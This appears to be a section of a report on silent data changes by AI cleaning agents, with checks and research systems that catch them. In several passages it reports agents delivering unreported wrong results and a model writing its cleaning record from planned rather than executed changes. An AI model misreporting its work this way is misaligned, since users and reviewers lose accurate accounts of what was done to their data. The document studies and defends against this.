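A user who has kept the raw file can find most silent changes with a few comparisons between it and the cleaned file, and can ask a code agent to run them. The assistant has to work on a copy of the raw file, and every row needs a key that cleaning leaves unchanged.

The wage file has no employee numbers, so the simplest key is each row's position in the raw file. Someone has to add it before any cleaning, since sorting or deleting rows changes the positions. The total number of rows should come from the file itself and not from the loaded table, which may already lack malformed lines. For the wage file, counting the lines and subtracting one for the header gives 1,000. (For files with line breaks inside entries, such as free-text comments, this count is too high.)

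### Comparing the cleaned table with the raw one

The quickest comparison is a balance of rows:

rows in + rows added = rows out + rows removed by each named rule.

The formula includes added rows because a join can duplicate some workers and drop others. If a script coerces the wages and drops the blanks, the balance is 1,000 = 800 + 200, and the user can ask why a rule about missing wages removed anyone from a file where every worker had one. Rules can overlap, so the count should include each row once, under the first rule that removes it. If 30 rows are duplicates, 50 lack a wage and 10 fall into both groups, the rules remove 70 rows, not 80.

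The balance looks normal if the averaging function skips blanks, so the user also needs the number of values used in each average.

A cell-by-cell comparison matches rows in the original and cleaned tables by their key and lists every difference. Grouping the differences by kind makes a long list easier to read. For example, 200 differences caused by coercion can be summarized in one line as "200 entries with a euro sign are now blank".

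Comparing the share of missing values before and after cleaning is most useful when done by group. In the coerced column, the share rises from 0% to 20% overall, but it stays at 0% in the North and reaches 40% in the South, which puts the regional comparison at risk. Grouping by the format of the raw entries shows the problem even more directly, because every entry with a euro sign is blank and no other entry is. This check has to run right after the conversion, before a script drops the rows or fills the blanks.

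The same check can prevent the error. In pandas, `(raw["wage"].notna() & clean["wage"].isna()).sum()` counts the entries that had content before the conversion and are blank after it, as long as both tables still have the same rows. A script that stops when this count is above zero would have stopped here, because the count was 200.

A list of the category labels that appear only in the cleaned table reveals new groups such as "Other". It misses the 100 blank contract entries that an assistant recoded as "permanent", because that label already existed. A table with the old labels as rows and the new labels as columns shows that 100 entries changed from blank to "permanent".

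The next table shows which faults three of these checks expose when someone compares only the raw file with the final one.

| Fault | Row balance | Cell comparison | Missing shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 wages coerced, blanks skipped in the average | no | yes | yes |
| 200 wages coerced, rows dropped | yes | yes | no |
| 200 wages coerced, blanks filled with 16 | no | yes | no |
| 20 wages of 26 retyped as 62 | no | yes | no |
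| 100 blank contracts labelled permanent | no | yes | yes |
| 50 wages of −1 left in place | no | no | no |

Comparing the two files can't expose the last fault, because both contain the same −1. A profile of the raw column's smallest, largest and most common values would show it. The cell comparison catches everything else, but it needs a key and can't be run on an output that contains only averages.

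Finally, the user can recompute the main result under each reasonable treatment. Dropping the 200 rows gives a regional gap of 14 euros, filling the blanks with the overall mean gives 10.5, and reading the entries correctly gives 10, so the result depends on the treatment. But someone who believes the wages are really missing would try only the first two and get a range of 10.5 to 14, which excludes the true gap. The earlier assumption that South wages lie between 12 and 40 euros gives a wider range, 4.4 to 15.6, which includes it. Treatments can also agree on a wrong gap, as dropping the rows and filling the blanks with the South's own mean both give 14.

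### The cleaning record

A cleaning record lists these counts together, in the order the steps ran. The full record below is for the version of the wage analysis that coerces the column and drops the blanks.

| Line | Step | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source | wage file as uploaded, 1,000 rows; unchanged copy kept |
| 2 | Key | position of each row in the raw file, 1 to 1,000 |
| 3 | Loading | 1,000 rows read, 0 skipped; wage column stored as text |
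| 4 | Conversion | wage to number: 800 converted, 200 unreadable and set to blank, for example "€26,00" |
| 5 | Removal | rule "blank wage": 200 rows (North 0, South 200) |
| 6 | Filling | none |
| 7 | Labels | North and South unchanged; no new labels |
| 8 | Balance | 1,000 in = 800 out + 200 removed |
| 9 | Result | North 30 (500 wages), South 16 (300 wages), gap 14 |
| 10 | Other treatments | gap of 10.5 if the overall mean fills the blanks |

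Line 4 exposes the problem because it quotes an entry. A reader who sees "€26,00" labelled "unreadable" can tell that the script failed on an ordinary wage. Without the example, the reader couldn't tell what the 200 unreadable entries were. Line 5 shows that the loss is one-sided but not that it was avoidable, and line 8 balances perfectly despite the loss. In the corrected record, line 4 would read "800 plain numbers converted; 200 entries with a euro sign and decimal comma converted; 0 unreadable", line 5 would list no removals and the gap in line 9 would be 10.

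The counts should come from code that ran on the data. If the model instead writes the record from the changes it planned, the record can be wrong. Dutta and Moharir found the same kind of error in summaries that disagreed with the queries that followed them.

In *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, Fadlallah (2026) proposes a longer record for AI agents, with separate entries for the suspected issue, the requirement the data should meet, the evidence for that requirement and the action. An agent can then record that wages should be numbers, and that 200 of them are not, without changing anything yet. Fadlallah also proposes a reversible script that applies the approved changes but preserves the original values.

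### How researchers report the same things

Medical research has conventions for this. Researchers following STROBE, a 22-item checklist from 2007 for reporting observational studies, should report the number of people at each stage, why people dropped out, how many have missing data for each variable of interest, and how the analysis handled the gaps. The checklist also suggests a flow diagram, which is standard in reports of randomised trials. For the wage file, the diagram would show 1,000 workers in the first box, 200 exclusions and their reason in a side box, and the remaining 800 workers in the final box, with 500 in the North and 300 in the South.

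Sterne and colleagues went further in their 2009 *BMJ* guidance on missing data, asking researchers to give reasons for missing values where possible, describe any important differences between people with complete and incomplete data, and state the assumptions behind the analysis. They also advised researchers who use multiple imputation to compare its results with those from an analysis of the complete cases.

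These rules would force a report to mention the 200 workers and, under the 2009 guidance, that all of them were in the South. But a diagram with the entry "excluded, wage missing (200)" would pass a checklist even though no wage was missing. Reporting standards start with the data that reach the analysis, and errors in loading or conversion happen before that. The remedy is to review the cleaning code as well. Plantpopnet, a network of ecologists who study ribwort plantain, does this for data from 65 plant populations, which 75 site coordinators in 17 countries have submitted since 2014. *Quality Assurance Framework for the Design, Collection and Curation of Standard Data Products* (Buckley, Finn and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's reproducible cleaning workflow, which colleagues reviewed along with its scripts in 2019 and 2020. Researchers can then cite the exact version of the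 dataset they used.

Most people who ask a chat assistant for an average will not ask someone else to review its script, so the checks have to be built into the tool they use.

### An agent that has to declare its operations

The Fail Loudly runtime by Yan and colleagues sits between an AI agent and the data. The agent must choose one of eight types of operation and fill in that type's fields. "Scan" loads a table, and the runtime records its source, columns and row count. "Probe" inspects columns and reports the frequency of each value, the range and the share of blanks. "Query" runs a database query with named inputs and a named output, "Python" runs other code, and "Answer" submits the result. The other three find files, inspect them with shell commands and stack tables on top of each other.

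Because every operation names its input tables, the runtime can compare a proposed query with what it has already observed about those tables. It skips a check if the check doesn't support the query's structure or if the necessary observations are missing. The runtime rejects the query only if the observations contradict it, and then returns the evidence and a hint to the agent.

The rule for filters shows how strict the second step is. Suppose a query keeps only rows where the country is "United States". Let *L* be the list of values that Probe returned for that column, *d* the number of distinct non-blank values in the column, and τ the largest number of values that Probe will list. The runtime treats the list as complete only if

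0 < *d* ≤ τ and *L* contains exactly *d* entries, all different.

If the complete list is "USA" and "Canada", the runtime rejects a filter for "United States" and returns both names. It allows the query if the agent has seen only the first few rows, because "United States" could appear in a later one. Another rule, for joins without a matching condition, stopped the faulty join of two top-five lists described earlier. The agent then matched the entries by rank.

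On 1,054 tasks, silent errors (which the paper defines as unreported wrong results) fell from 405 with the DS-STAR agent to 289 with the runtime, and tasks with no result fell from 84 to 24. Among tasks with a delivered result, the share with a wrong transformation fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, but the share with the wrong scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. This difference makes sense, because a join without a condition looks wrong whatever the question is, while noticing that a filter keeps the wrong year requires understanding the question.

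The two systems differ in more than their checks, so the whole reduction can't be credited to the checks. When Yan and colleagues switched off the checks, feedback and automatic repair, the number of silent errors rose from 289 to 377. When they instead removed the first stage, which gathers evidence from the files and tracks how much of each file the agent has seen, the number rose to 409. Examining the data beforehand therefore mattered at least as much as catching mistakes afterwards. On the 104 tasks of one benchmark, the runtime cost $1.16 in total and took 89 seconds per task, compared with $3.47 and 307 seconds for DS-STAR.

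The runtime would probably not stop the coercion of the 200 wages, because none of the rules the paper spells out rejects a conversion that leaves blanks. It would record a Python step with `errors="coerce"`, and a later Probe would report that 20% of the wages are blank, but only if the agent requested one. The runtime can also have a model rewrite a failed query. It keeps both versions and rejects a rewrite that draws on different source data, but a rewrite that excludes blank wages would use the same source and could pass.

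### Fixed thresholds and preserved originals

The monitor in Khurana's system, ADP-MA, checks for blanks and lost rows using the thresholds described earlier. It also warns if a table grows by 500% or more, which catches joins that multiply rows many times over. A join that lists every worker twice grows the table by only 100%, so it doesn't trigger this warning. The monitor needs no language model and adds little time, taking 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per task out of a total of about 16 to 37 seconds.

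ADP-MA also has a more precise tool, a contract that the planning agent writes before a step runs. It specifies the columns the step needs, the columns it must preserve, and whether the output should have the same number of rows as the input, fewer, more or any number. Converting wages to numbers, for example, should leave the row count unchanged. Dropping 200 rows in that step would break the contract, even though a 20% loss is too small to trigger the row alarm. However, a language model writes the contract, and if it allows fewer rows because cleaning can remove them, the contract won't catch the loss.

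A contract on row counts can't detect wages that turned blank in rows that stayed in the table. The simplest protection against this is to keep the original entry. In QUIETT, a system by Najpande and colleagues, a transformation may reorganise information but not discard it. Each step may touch only the columns it has declared. Where the new format would lose source information, the system adds columns to preserve it, which was necessary in 13% of web tables. In the wage file, a column `wage_raw` would hold "€26,00" next to the numeric column. Anyone who opened the table later could look for rows where `wage_raw` has content and the numeric column is blank.

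Preserving information doesn't guarantee better answers. Answers to questions were worse with the transformed table than with the raw one for 9% of web tables and 7% of tables with hierarchical headings. Cells that held several values caused 62.6% of these cases, type conversion 18.0% and replaced values 17.5%.

### Warnings for the user

The systems described so far return their findings mainly to the agent. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead presents an agent's work to the user, who may not be able to read code. A second agent follows the first agent's log, summarises each stage at five levels of detail, and attaches a warning to any stage that looks suspicious. The user can ask for the reason for a warning, choose from suggested repairs or have the system check a result.

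In the paper's example, a sales manager wants to forecast demand for 500 combinations of shops and products. The agent computes averages over past sales. These averages are blank at the start of each series, where there are no past sales yet, and the agent then removes every row with a blank. The manager sees a warning that the `dropna()` command deletes early sales records that could still be useful, and chooses the option to keep rows with partial history.

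Chen and colleagues tested MUSE with 15 people, five in each of three groups. One group saw raw logs, one saw summaries with warnings, and one used MUSE, which detected problems the same way as the summaries but let people act on a warning where it appeared. Participants fixed an average of 2.8 warnings with MUSE and 0.8 with the summaries. Both groups completed 90% of their tasks correctly, compared with 50% for the group with raw logs. Warnings may therefore help a lot, but the study can't show that fixing more of them led to better analyses. With five people per group, any of these figures could change considerably in a larger test.

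People mostly acted on warnings that had an obvious remedy. Warnings about a model tested on only one split of the data led to seven requests for revision. Warnings about what the data meant led to two revisions and one question, although unverified assumptions about columns were the most common type, at 56%. This matters for silent changes because detecting them can depend on knowing what a value means, such as whether −1 is a wage or a code, and the users best placed to answer that question may still skip it.

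A second language model can also check the first model's output before the user sees it. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested a setup in which one model proposed an output and another criticised it over up to three rounds. This raised Claude 4 Sonnet's F1 score for finding wrong cells in 100 public tables with planted errors from 0.191 to 0.465, but used about six times as many tokens. The setup tended to do harm when the task was to write a cleaning procedure. The critic raised unfounded objections, and the first model revised its output to meet them. The share of steps that referred to columns that actually exist fell for all four models tested, although no single drop was statistically clear.

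This reversed when the critic had to test its objections by running code and the first model acted only on objections that cited specific evidence in the data. The score for cleaning procedures was then 5.3 percentage points higher than a single model's. Giving one model the same code tools to check its own work did not help. For the wage file, the first model would act on "200 entries such as '€26,00' are blank after conversion" but not on "the conversion looks risky".

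### What caution costs

An agent can avoid wrong repairs by making none, but then it leaves real errors in the data. Fadlallah's experiment gives some idea of how much this matters. It tested seven configurations on three datasets: credit data, health records and radiation monitor readings. Each configuration worked on the original of each dataset and on a version with 30 to 33 planted errors and five unusual but valid values. The experiment ran each combination three times, for 126 runs in total.

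One configuration used no language model. It profiled the columns and applied fixed checks for missing values, duplicates, types and ranges. The other six used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. One saw only the column descriptions and up to ten sample rows, and the other five received increasing help, from column profiles to a cautious policy that allowed a repair only with sufficient evidence. The table shows how four of the seven configurations performed on the planted errors. Precision is the share of reported issues that were real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that the configuration found.

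| Configuration | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| profiling and fixed checks, no model | 0.687 | 0.484 | 0.561 |
| model with column descriptions and sample rows | 0.074 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| model with profiles and executable checks | 0.884 | 0.267 | 0.402 |
| model with all aids and the cautious policy | 0.885 | 0.302 | 0.421 |

Plain profiling found the most errors, and on the original data it took less than a tenth of a second, compared with 139 seconds for the cautious configuration. A stronger model might well reverse this ranking. But the result in the second row is a good reason not to let any assistant clean a table after looking at only its first few lines.

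The cautious configuration made no unsafe or unnecessary changes, but it also made no direct repairs. Its policy doesn't explain the safety, because the three configurations before it in the sequence had also made no unsafe or unnecessary changes. The policy only made repairs less likely. The profiling configuration was less restrictive. About 77% of its proposed repairs concerned values that needed repair, 6% concerned values that it should have left alone or only flagged, and 17% matched no planted case. However, none of its repairs contained the correct value. Finding an error is a separate problem from determining the correct value, and hardly any configuration solved the second problem without a clean reference.

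Caution has another drawback that the experiment didn't measure. When someone needs an average, a cell left alone still affects the result. An assistant that flags the 200 wages, repairs none of them and computes the regional means from what is left still reports a gap of 14 euros. Flagging protects the user only if the assistant also explains how it treated the flagged values in the calculation.

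### When to ask, act or flag

Fadlallah's framework sorts decisions into six classes: safe repair, repair that depends on a stated assumption, flag only, preserve as possibly valid, refer to a person, and reject the repair. For the user, this means the assistant can ask before it acts, act and report what it did, or leave the value alone and flag it.

The choice depends on how clear the right treatment is, how much the treatment affects the result, and whether the user is likely to know the answer. The cases from earlier sections are fairly easy to sort by these criteria.

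| Case | Behaviour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 200 wages typed as "€26,00" | act and report | only one sensible reading |
| 50 wages of −1 | treat as blank and report | a wage can't be negative |
| "03/04/2021" with no day above 12 in the column | ask | the user probably knows the country |
| 100 blank contract types | ask, or report a range of 60% to 70% | the answer depends on how staff filled in the form |
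| one hourly wage of 62 euros | leave it and flag it | it may be real |

An assistant should ask before deleting rows more often than before converting them, because the people in deleted rows will also be missing from every later analysis of the table. It can decide whether to ask by recomputing the result without those rows. If dropping 12 incomplete rows moves the gap from 10 to 10.01 euros, a line in the report is enough, but if the gap moves to 14 euros, the assistant should ask first. How large a difference matters depends on the decision the user is about to make, which the assistant may not know, but it can always give both figures.

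An assistant that asks whenever it is unsure can ask too many questions, or ask ones the user can't answer. Some of the seven data scientists whom Chen and colleagues interviewed before building MUSE wanted the tool to consult them before it took actions with unintended results, but others already felt overwhelmed by its output. The paper also warns that questions can push responsibility back to users who don't know enough to answer. A manager who reads "Should I coerce unparseable values?" will probably agree, and the assistant then has permission to make the harmful change. Someone who has said yes to ten questions about stray spaces may say yes to the eleventh question without reading it.

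People also differ in how much they want to check. Of the 15 participants in the MUSE study, Chen and colleagues counted three who largely trusted the agent, eight who looked at selected outputs and four who examined the steps carefully. Constant questions from the agent suit people who check carefully, but people who largely trust it learn to click "yes" without checking.

Fewer and better questions would avoid most of this. Chen and colleagues suggest giving the reason for the proposed action, the data it would affect and its likely influence on the result with each question. The assistant can inspect the whole table first, group the problems by kind, and ask about the few that could change the answer. One sentence would cover the 200 wages: "200 of the 500 South wages are typed like '€26,00'; I read them as euros and cents, which gives a South mean of 20 instead of 16." The assistant doesn't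 need to ask a question here, because a user who disagrees can reply.

If a job runs overnight or the answer goes out by email, nobody may be there to respond to the assistant's questions. The assistant then needs a default that someone can undo, such as keeping every row and original entry, and it should put each unanswered question next to the number it affects.
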